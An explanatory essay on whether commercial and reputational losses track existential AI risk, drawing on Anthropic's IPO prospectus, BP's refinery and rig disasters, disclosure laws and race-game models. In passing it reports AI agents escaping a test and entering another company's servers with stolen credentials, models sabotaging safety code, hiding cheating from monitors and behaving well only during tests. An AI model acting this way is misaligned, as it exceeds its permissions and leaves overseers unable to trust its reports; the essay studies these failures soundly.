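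Anthropic warns investors that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI could pose an existential risk if developers don't build and run it with appropriate safeguards. In that sentence, it doesn't estimate the danger itself or state that it shares the concern. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

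Elsewhere, Anthropic explains how various dangers could affect the company. Ortutay quotes several of these passages, which amount to the following:

| What might happen | What Anthropic tells investors could follow |
|---|---|
| Its models improve faster than it can put safety measures in place | Safety incidents, intervention by regulators and damage to its reputation |
| Any developer's frontier model causes a serious safety incident | Damage to the whole industry's reputation, a public backlash and sweeping regulation |
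| AI speeds up research until the company can't evaluate or safeguard new models | Harm to its business |
| People misuse its models because the safeguards fail | Harm to the company |

Each row starts with a hazard that could injure people anywhere and ends with a loss for shareholders. In the first three rows, the loss depends partly on people being alive to write new rules or take their business elsewhere. An incident that killed everyone would do more harm than any other, but nobody would be left to regulate the company.

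US securities law explains much of this. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the material factors that make them risky, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If it leaves one out, investors who lose money may be able to sue. No shareholder could sue after extinction, so warning investors about it is legally useful mainly because fear of it could lead to new laws or public hostility beforehand.

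Chakravorti argues that AI companies need a second prospectus covering the risks to people other than investors. Political criticism of the sale also focused on investors. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked Anthropic for failing to address the possible threat to Americans' retirements and the financial system. Warren also called for safeguards on advanced AI.

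The prospectus also treats excessive caution as a danger to the business. Mills reports that Anthropic told investors its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that the models' abilities might then advance faster than its safety measures. The company has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, and some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. If Anthropic stopped selling a model for six months to make it safer, the company would lose the sales and still have to pay for the computing.

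Anthropic's legal structure is supposed to make it consider more than money. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests, which excludes almost all of the billions of people who might die in an AI disaster.

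Ordinary shareholders have little control either. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and Mowshowitz notes that they and the employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The founders' majority could protect safety from investors who wanted faster profits. It also means a pension fund worried about extinction couldn't outvote the founders, even if every other outside shareholder joined it.

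### How investors responded

Anthropic sold investors 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

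The worked example uses a round $1 trillion for the company's value, but AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) gives $1.5 trillion. At that value, the company would leave a risk of 1 in 1,500 instead of 1 in 1,000.

Anthropic's shares fell in their first week. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, linked the fall to the company's governance and the supply of shares. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) describes investors as wary of the debt and money going into data centres, and adds that a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia had dampened excitement about AI. By 3 December the shares had recovered to a record high of about $123, according to *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026). If that figure is right, investors who had paid $83 were up 48%.

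The buyers may still have thought extinction was possible. Someone who believed in a 10% chance of it could sensibly buy the shares, because refusing would not have made that person any safer. The warning was also not new, since Amodei had signed a public statement in 2023 that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Investors had therefore had more than three years to consider it.

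An event study couldn't isolate the warning's effect either, because Anthropic had no listed shares when it filed the prospectus. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, give some idea of how investors responded to other news. Mowshowitz reports that these markets implied Anthropic's value fell by about 4% on news that its quarterly revenue had grown by "only" 45% in three months.

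Even a large change in beliefs about extinction would be hard to see in the share price. If every investor went overnight from ignoring the danger to expecting a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the formula above implies that Anthropic's shares would fall by 10%. That is less than the 13% they fell between the opening and the close on their first day of trading.

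## Visible failures and hidden dangers

Even a developer that badly wanted to avoid causing extinction would need a way to tell which of its models were dangerous. Commercial losses are a good guide only if the failures that anger people most also reveal the most danger.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed research on what makes people afraid of a technology. Experts judged risks mainly by the number of deaths, while the public also considered whether a hazard seemed uncontrollable, unfamiliar or able to kill many people at once. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, but it cost the nuclear industry enormously because people took it as a sign that reactors weren't safe.

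Peter Sandman, a consultant who advised companies on public anger, estimated a correlation of about 0.2 between how much harm a hazard does and how much it upsets people. At that level, differences in harm would explain only about 4% of the variation in anger. This is a rule of thumb for hazards of all kinds, and nobody has measured the correlation for AI.

People could become very afraid of AI that escaped human control, because it would be about as uncontrollable and unfamiliar as a hazard can be. But anger usually needs an event that people can picture and a company they can blame. Microsoft's chatbot Tay provided both within 16 hours of its release. A model that could help someone design a virus provides neither until someone uses it that way, and a model that hides its aims may look exactly like one without hidden aims.

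### Embarrassing and dangerous failures

A failure can embarrass a company without pointing to existential danger, and the reverse is also possible:

| | Points to existential danger | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing | AI agents escape from a test and break into another company's servers | A chatbot posts racist messages |
| Not embarrassing | A model recognises safety tests and behaves well only during them | A model writes summaries that are slightly too long |

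In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Commercial loss is a reasonable measure of danger for failures like this, since anyone can see why they are alarming.

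Reputational and commercial losses are least adequate as a proxy for danger when a model behaves well only during tests. Its developer gets excellent safety scores and can advertise them, so the fault may bring in customers. The developer could not detect this danger by looking at lost sales.

Embarrassing but harmless faults are also a problem, because investigating them takes time. Suppose a developer logs 1,000 faults in a year, of which 10 are signs of serious danger, and has enough staff to investigate 100. If it picks the 100 most embarrassing faults, and embarrassment is unrelated to danger, it will find one of the 10 on average, the same as if it had picked at random.

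### BP's injury rate

The closest precedent comes from oil refineries, where people distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents such as slips, falls and car crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing the leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once.

On 23 March 2005, contract workers at BP's Texas City refinery went to a lunch celebrating their excellent personal injury record, according to Insurance Journal (2012). They then went back to their temporary trailers, near a processing unit that operators were restarting after maintenance.

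The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes how operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The gauge had shown the level falling while the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm failed to go off.

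The liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the pressure opened safety valves that sent it to a drum too small to hold it. The liquid then shot out of a 113-foot stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured another 180. Those killed were in and around the trailers, some of which stood only 121 feet from the drum. Financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion.

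BP had plenty of warning. The stack had released flammable material eight times in the preceding years, and the liquid had risen too high during most of the unit's start-ups. Neither BP nor Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, investigated. In 2002, BP engineers proposed connecting the stack to a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapour, but the company chose a cheaper option.

BP missed the danger partly because it relied on its injury rate, the number of recordable injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers. BP's version counted a death the same as an injury, and the official US version left deaths out.

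Suppose a refinery cuts its injuries from 20 a year to 10, while neglected equipment raises the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Even at the higher risk, the refinery has about a 90% chance of going ten years without an explosion, and during those years its managers would see only the drop in injuries.

After the disaster, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel examined all five of BP's US refineries and found that BP had greatly improved personal safety but had mistaken this for evidence of process safety, which gave the company a "false sense of confidence".

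BP also had some figures that were relevant to explosions, but the panel concluded that the company apparently didn't understand or accept what they indicated about the risk of a major accident. The Chemical Safety Board found that federal workplace inspectors had also relied on injury rates, concentrating on sites where they were high and so paying less attention to rare catastrophes.

The Board blamed cost-cutting, including targets to reduce budgets by 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005. The Baker Panel, which wasn't asked to establish the causes of the explosion, lacked the information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to cut costs. But a company can neglect a danger without knowingly choosing profit over safety, because a budget cut may look harmless to managers who trust a measure that shows everything improving.

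### The same mistake on the Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, executives from BP and its drilling contractor Transocean flew out to the Deepwater Horizon, partly to congratulate the crew on having no injuries that made anyone miss a day's work. The crew had gone seven years without one, according to Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)*. The well blew out on the day of the visit.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) explains that BP and Transocean staff misread a pressure test and believed the well was sealed. Oil and gas then flowed towards the rig for almost an hour before anyone noticed. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reports that six weeks earlier, the same well had flowed for 33 minutes before workers realised, and that BP did nothing about the slow response.

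Transocean continued to trust its injury figures even after the disaster. It told shareholders that 2010, the year eleven people died on its rig, was its "best year in safety performance" (Barr, *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, 2011). Its top executives received safety bonuses, but after widespread criticism they gave the money, more than $250,000, to a memorial fund (Occupational Health & Safety, *About Those Bonuses*, 2011).

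Losing over $1.5 billion at its Texas City refinery gave BP a financial reason to improve, but it didn't change how the company judged danger on a drilling rig. BP had written policies for managing major risks, yet the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that neither BP nor Transocean had taken effective responsibility for applying such policies at the well.

### Do small accidents predict large ones?

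BP's mistake resembles an old and popular idea. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, argued in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Many managers concluded that preventing small accidents would also prevent large ones. If the ratio were fixed, halving minor injuries would halve major ones.

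Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, criticized this reasoning in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because the original records have disappeared. Manuele also pointed to American insurance data from 1999 to 2003, when injury claims under $2,000 became 34% less frequent but claims over $50,000 only 7% less frequent. Employers evidently got much better at preventing small injuries than large ones.

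The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) reached a similar conclusion about drilling. Large accidents have many causes, most of them unrelated to those that personal safety programmes address. The reverse may work better, since a good programme for preventing large accidents can also reduce injuries. For example, a working gauge on the Texas City tower could have prevented small spills as well as the explosion, while better handrails would have prevented only falls.

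Heinrich's defenders can fairly reply that the original ratio described accidents of the same kind. The eight earlier releases from the Texas City stack were like the explosion in this way, and anyone who had investigated them would have learned a lot about the danger. So minor failures can predict major ones very well when they have the same cause.

When assessing an AI precaution, it is more useful to ask whether it removes a cause that small failures share with catastrophes than to ask whether small failures matter. A developer that removes such a cause while fixing an ordinary fault also makes catastrophe less likely. If it removes only the visible sign, its record improves but the danger remains, much as BP's injury rate could improve without reducing the risk of a major accident.

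### Precautions that serve both purposes

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which an ordinary fault and a dangerous one had the same cause. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained, such as reasoning about how to hide its aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

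Stopping the models from learning to cheat would also have prevented the sabotage, even if the developer's only motive was to please customers who want working programs. This is good evidence for the optimistic case, although the researchers deliberately made cheating easy to learn, and the sabotage took place in a test.

The researchers then tried ordinary safety training, using chatbot-style conversations. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved on some tasks it performed as an agent. A company that judged the model by chatbot users' complaints would have considered the problem solved.

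Another remedy had almost the opposite effect. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating but mostly stopped misbehaving in other situations. Apparently it no longer learned to associate cheating with being the kind of system that harms people. The change made the model less dangerous but no more useful to a customer who wanted working code, so a company guided by sales would have had no reason to try it.

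Some precautions can make danger harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, which lets people check it for signs of trouble. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model at OpenAI for writing down plans to cheat. This prevented some of the cheating, but the model learned to do the rest without mentioning it. The developer would then see cleaner reasoning but could no longer rely on it to reveal cheating.

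It can be hard to tell whether a precaution has worked. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or lying about its work. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition improved its behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

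Of the precautions companies take to protect their reputations, those against misuse probably do the most to reduce existential danger, since safeguards against criminal use also hinder people trying to build biological weapons. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes tests in which experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement.

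Safeguards that take an expert several hours to bypass may stop an impulsive criminal, but not a patient and well-funded group. The institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, though some companies protected their models better than others. These safeguards also do little about a model that pursues its own aims.

None of this gives developers reason to expect the problem to become easier to see. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concluded that the most advanced models were becoming harder to oversee.

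### When silence pays

So far the proxy has failed because people don't notice the danger. It can also fail because a company that does notice it has a reason to keep quiet. A company that expects to lose business when a problem becomes public can avoid the loss by fixing the problem or by hiding it.

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models has been deceiving its overseers. If the company announces this, it will lose $2 billion in sales. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that someone finds out, in which case the scandal will cost $10 billion. The expected cost of silence is only $1 billion, so a company that cares only about money will say nothing. In the terms used earlier, q is too low. The company could save even more by never running the test that would have revealed the deception.

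A larger penalty for failure can make this worse. If customers became twice as sensitive to danger and the cost of an honest announcement rose to $4 billion, the company would have even more reason to hide the problem, unless the cost of a scandal also rose.

People in the oil industry recognise this temptation. Chris Beckett, the former head of Pacific Drilling, told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Human Factors of Process Safety and Worker Empowerment* (2018) that other companies were shocked when Pacific Drilling shared full details of its safety incidents. He attributed this to the fear that an admitted mistake would "come back and bite you".

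Individual workers have the same fear. At Texas City, some staff worried about retaliation if they reported safety problems. In a review on the Deepwater Horizon just before the blowout, only 46.3% of participants felt they could report, without fear of reprisal, a mistake that had created a risk. When so many workers are afraid to report mistakes, managers will think the rig is much safer than its crew does.

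Fear of punishment also slowed the investigation. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the legal stakes had limited what BP and Transocean told investigators and the public. Transocean disputed the Board's authority and began complying with its demands for documents only in 2013, three years after the disaster. Several official inquiries had already published their findings without that evidence.

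### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely AI safety researchers can speak to outsiders. OpenAI had dismissed three of them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some of the information may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

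A week later, OpenAI said it had dismissed the three over a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details, but said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

The researchers disagreed in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. According to Chan, Korbak was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job. The letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

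Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements. Companies have good reasons to withhold some information, such as details that would help people attack their systems. OpenAI had also allowed an outside group to investigate an embarrassing failure, and METR published a detailed report on it in late August. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the company was simply hiding its problems.

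But the dismissals could discourage openness even if OpenAI's account is correct. The three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about their departure had made colleagues less willing to disagree about safety. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and may have fewer of them. OpenAI could reduce this effect by explaining more clearly what employees may discuss with evaluators.

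### Whether disclosure rules solve the problem

One reply is that the law can make companies reveal dangers they would prefer to hide. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Deadlines matter because companies can also cause harm by reporting incidents late. For example, the Australian government learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June.

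SB 53 covers some dangers that would never embarrass a company by themselves. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. This is much better than waiting for customers to complain, although a developer can report only the deception it detects.

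Under either law, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. In the example above, a 10% chance of paying that would add only $100,000 to the $1 billion expected cost of silence. To make disclosure cheaper than silence, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion. Raising the chance of discovery above 20% would have the same effect without any fine, so disclosure laws will probably do more good by helping people find hidden problems than by punishing companies for hiding them.

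Employees are most likely to know about a hidden problem. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff responsible for safety who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't give the same protection to conversations with a private evaluator such as METR, which is where the OpenAI dispute arose.

The law also keeps incident reports out of public records, and the state publishes only anonymous summaries. This reduces the money a developer loses by reporting honestly. If reporting a deceptive model privately costs the developer $100 million instead of $2 billion, it is better off reporting the model even when the chance of being caught is only 10%. But customers and investors then won't know which developer had the problem, so they can't punish it. Public disclosure would make commercial losses a better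 measure of danger, but it would also give companies more reason to hide what they find.

Outside auditors could help by looking for problems themselves. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements a voluntary accord that developers signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check against.

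An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to please it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories in the group went on to pollute less.

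The White House accord could copy this arrangement, but measuring smoke from a chimney is much easier than detecting whether a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. The Baker Panel found that BP's own safety audits had concentrated on whether the refineries had the legally required management systems, and hadn't established whether those systems made the refineries safer. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by confirming that a developer has a safety team and a published plan but missing that its model behaves well only during tests.

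## Competition and an industry's shared reputation

Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer's new AI system behaves well only during tests. Fixing the fault might take six months, and a rival could win the developer's customers in that time. The basic model left out rivals, but a company with competitors must also count the sales it would lose through the delay.

### A race that neither company wants

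In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked whether AI companies have enough reason to be careful. They found that customers, liability law and regulation encourage caution, as in other industries, but thought these incentives were weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and its developer may not know either. Much of the harm would fall on outsiders, and in 2019 few rules dealt with AI specifically.

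Competition weakens these incentives further because speed is worth more to a company with rivals. Askell and colleagues call the result a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if they all took care, but each expects to do better by taking less care.

A small game shows how this happens. Askell and colleagues use letters for the payoffs, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Two developers, A and B, can each test a new model for six months or release it now. Their profits, in billions of dollars, are:

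| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 2, B gets 13 |
| A releases now | A gets 13, B gets 2 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

When both release now, neither gains a head start and the faults in their untested models put customers off. But if B tests, A earns 13 by releasing now and 10 by testing. If B releases now, A earns 6 by also releasing now and 2 by testing. A therefore releases now whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so each earns 6, when each would have earned 10 if both had tested.

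If one company owned both models, it would earn 20 by testing both and 12 by releasing both now, so it would test them without anyone forcing it to. Splitting the business between two rivals removes this commercial reason to be careful.

A large enough penalty can restore it. Suppose customers and courts take a further sum from any company that releases an untested model. If the sum is more than $4 billion, A will test whatever B does. If it is less than $3 billion, A will release now whatever B does. In between, A's choice depends on how far it trusts B. Let p be the chance, in A's opinion, that B will test. With a penalty of $3.5 billion, A tests if

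10p + 2(1 − p) > 9.5p + 2.5(1 − p)

which is true when p is above 0.5. The same commercial loss can therefore be enough in an industry whose members trust each other and too little in one whose members don't.

Trust is one of five things that Askell and colleagues think make cooperation more likely. The other four are changes to the payoffs, such as reducing how much a company loses if it is the only careful one. OpenAI tried something like this in 2018, when it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Amodei's "race to the top" would also change the payoffs if customers paid enough extra for a careful company's model.

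Cooperation is easier when companies meet repeatedly. Suppose A and B release a new model every year, and each will stop testing for good if the other ever skips its tests. Skipping them raises A's profit by 3 this year but lowers it by 4 in every later year. A will keep testing as long as next year's profits are worth at least 43% as much to it as this year's. At an interest rate of 10% they are worth 91% as much, so cooperation should last. But if A thinks there is a 60% chance that this year's release will settle the race permanently, next year's profits are worth only 36% as much, and A skips the tests. Klein and Leffler describe a similar problem with a seller that has a known closing date.

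The race may be less fierce than this. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues describe their analysis as one of "more pessimistic scenarios". They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from launching early, don't race to the bottom on safety. The answer they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. That is mildly encouraging for AI, but no drug company can sell a new medicine in the United States until a regulator has approved it, so the comparison gives little support to the idea that customers and investors alone would be enough.

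Competition law complicates any agreement between AI developers to slow down. A price war, like a race to release models, is a collective action problem for companies, but it benefits customers, so the law forbids companies from ending it by fixing prices. Two developers that agreed to delay their models for safety testing might have to show that they weren't just trying to avoid competing.

### Two ways for a company to fail

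Fear of going out of business can make a company more careful or less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric (2017) in which the owners of a failed company lose its future profits as well as its current assets. If accidents are the main threat to the company's survival, its owners may take more care than society needs. If low profits are the main threat, they take too little care, even less than the judgment-proof problem alone would cause.

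Suppose a start-up's future is worth $50 billion to its owners, and a $1 billion precaution would lower the chance of an accident that destroys the company by three percentage points. The precaution is worth 0.03 × 50 = $1.5 billion to the owners, so they pay for it. If the accident would do only $20 billion of harm to other people, the precaution saves those people $0.6 billion on average, and the owners are being more careful than the harm to others requires.

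Suppose the precaution also delays a launch, and the delay adds two percentage points to the chance that investors abandon the company. That costs the owners another $1 billion, so they skip the precaution. They would skip it even if the accident would do $200 billion of harm and the precaution would save the public $6 billion.

Some evidence suggests that companies short of money are more dangerous. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that US companies had more spills when their cash flow was low or had recently been low. In two natural experiments, spills increased after companies' finances worsened and decreased after they improved. These results fit Evans and Gilpatric's theory, but also a simpler explanation, that companies short of cash put off maintenance.

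Trout argued in 2025 that AI start-ups were more afraid of falling behind than of causing a rare accident. By one estimate, OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024 and spent about one and a half times its revenue on research and development. Investors valued it at roughly 75 times its annual revenue, and xAI at roughly 800 times. A company valued that highly has to grow extremely fast. If it stalls, it may have to close or sell itself to owners who will push even harder for growth.

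Anthropic was losing money when Trout wrote, but it has since made a profit and sold shares to the public. It can now survive a delay much more easily, so on Evans and Gilpatric's theory it should have become more careful. However, it still has to make its minimum payments for computing, so low profits could put it out of business.

Alphabet and Meta could fund AI research for years from their other businesses, yet they are competing hard too, so fear of failure can't be the whole explanation for the race.

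Competition rewards some safety spending, since fixing everyday faults such as hallucinations wins customers. But Trout argues that research into rare catastrophes gives a developer little advantage, and that rivals can often use the results for free. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are particularly neglected, although the survey measured researchers' views of their field rather than company spending.

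Evans and Gilpatric would address the survival motive by requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout objects that this could make things worse, because a company that must close when its assets fall below $10 billion is closer to closing than one that can continue until it has nothing. The objection seems right for a start-up struggling to raise money, but the rule could still keep such start-ups out of dangerous work.

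### When everyone shares the ruin

In the testing game, a company may cut corners even if it fears the consequences. David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even the fear of extinction may not slow a race, because dropping out does not protect a company from the disaster.

Tan's model has two players who could deploy AGI. They are states, with the United States and China as the obvious examples, but Tan expects the result to hold in any race where the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster would hurt everyone. V is the value of AGI to the winner, I is the cost of deploying it, and π is the chance that it works as intended. If it doesn't, each player suffers a loss of D. When the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

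leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D

The follower pays nothing and wins nothing, but faces the same chance of ruin as the leader. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's gives the advantage of leading, πV − I. D drops out because it affects both equally, which Tan calls the cancellation effect.

Suppose AGI is worth $1 trillion, costs $0.1 trillion to deploy and has a 90% chance of working as intended. The payoffs, in trillions of dollars, are:

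| | Ruin costs each player 10 | Ruin costs each player 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Follower | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Advantage of leading | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both players expect to lose money and would be better off if nobody deployed AGI, yet each still prefers to deploy first. Doubling the loss from ruin makes both worse off but neither more willing to wait.

Tan calls this situation the "suicide region". It covers every value of V high enough for leading to beat following, but too low for deployment to be worth its risk. In the example, it runs from about $0.11 trillion to $1.22 trillion. If ruin costs 20 instead of 10, the upper end rises to $2.33 trillion, so a worse disaster widens the range in which players race even though it is against their own interests.

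Fear can even speed up the race if each player thinks it is the safer one. Suppose a player believes its own AGI has a 90% chance of working as intended and its rival's has an 80% chance. Letting the rival lead then means a 20% chance of ruin instead of 10%, which adds another $1 trillion to the advantage of leading. The more the player fears ruin, the more this matters. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have all justified building powerful AI partly by the danger of leaving it to somebody else.

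A penalty that only the leader pays does not cancel. If the leader loses an extra amount P whenever its AGI goes wrong, the advantage of leading becomes

πV − I − (1 − π)P

A reputational penalty works like P, since customers punish the company that caused the harm. But in the example, P would have to exceed $8 trillion to make the player wait. That is several times what Anthropic is worth, and nobody could collect it after extinction. Tan calculates that P has to be 2D, or $20 trillion here, to make the leader as cautious as society would want, and accepts that no company or state could put up that much.

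Tan therefore wants developers to deposit money before they deploy AGI, and to lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. This should work better than Tan's equation implies, because the equation multiplies the penalty by the 10% chance of disaster, whereas a developer without a certificate would be certain to lose its deposit. In the example, a deposit of just over $0.8 trillion would then be enough to stop an uncertified deployment. That is still an enormous sum, and the scheme also requires someone who knows how to certify an AGI.

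### Whether a rival would build it anyway

The cancellation effect depends on the assumption that the other player will deploy AGI if the first one doesn't. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. The harm from nuclear war therefore counts fully against attacking first.

Developers often have to guess what their rivals will do. Let r be the chance that the rival deploys AGI if the first player waits. If neither deploys it, both get zero. If ruin costs $10 trillion, waiting has an expected cost of r × $1 trillion and going first has an expected cost of $0.2 trillion, so going first makes sense only if r is above 20%. That threshold rises to 60% if ruin costs $20 trillion and 92% if it costs $100 trillion. The size of the disaster therefore affects the decision whenever the rival's choice is uncertain, and a developer who argues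 that "they would build it anyway" needs much better evidence when the danger is extinction than when it is a large financial loss.

Tan discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) at RAND, a research organisation, in which both sides can hold back if misaligned AGI would harm them more than going first would benefit them. Tan replies that their model describes the time before a race starts, and that this race is already under way. But the sides can still slow down during a race if they can check on each other. Tan agrees that a leader who knew its rival was years behind would have time to be careful, but warns that a rival who saw the leader about to win might rush out an unsafe system.

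The model also assumes that the first deployment ends the race. If the rival later deploys its own AGI, the world faces both risks. If each system has an independent 10% chance of causing ruin, the chance that at least one does is 19%. A developer that expects its rival to deploy anyway can't claim that its own system merely replaces the rival's.

Finally, in the example the winner takes the whole prize. Companies usually share markets, and several frontier developers have large businesses. If the follower could expect 40% of the value, the advantage of leading would fall from $800 billion to $80 billion, slightly less than Anthropic raised in its share sale. For this reason, Tan suggests agreements to share the winnings. In the example, promising the loser about 48% would make the leader as patient as society would want.

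These assumptions fit an all-out contest between two hostile states better than they fit competition between American companies, which share a government that could stop them all. They would fit the companies more closely if AGI let its first owner permanently shut out the others, as some people in the industry believe it would.

### Paying for another company's failure

A company can lose customers because of something a rival did. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had long cheated in laboratory emissions tests. Its diesel cars could emit up to 40 times the pollution the tests showed. BMW and Mercedes-Benz had no part in the scandal, but many American customers seem to have thought less of their cars too.

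*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) studied how Volkswagen's 2015 emissions scandal affected other German carmakers in the United States. It estimated that the damage to German carmakers' shared reputation reduced the value customers placed on these other companies' cars by $2,057 on average and cut their annual US sales by 34.6%. Internet searches and Twitter comments also suggested that opinions of these companies had worsened.

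The other German companies' actual sales fell by less than 34.6%, because some people who no longer wanted a Volkswagen bought another German car instead. An earlier version of *Firms and Collective Reputation* estimated that these companies lost overall sales of about 105,000 vehicles in the United States, worth $5.2 billion. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How the Volkswagen Scandal Turned ‘Made in Germany’ Into a Liability*, one of the researchers warns companies that use a shared reputation in their marketing that one bad member can damage it for all of them.

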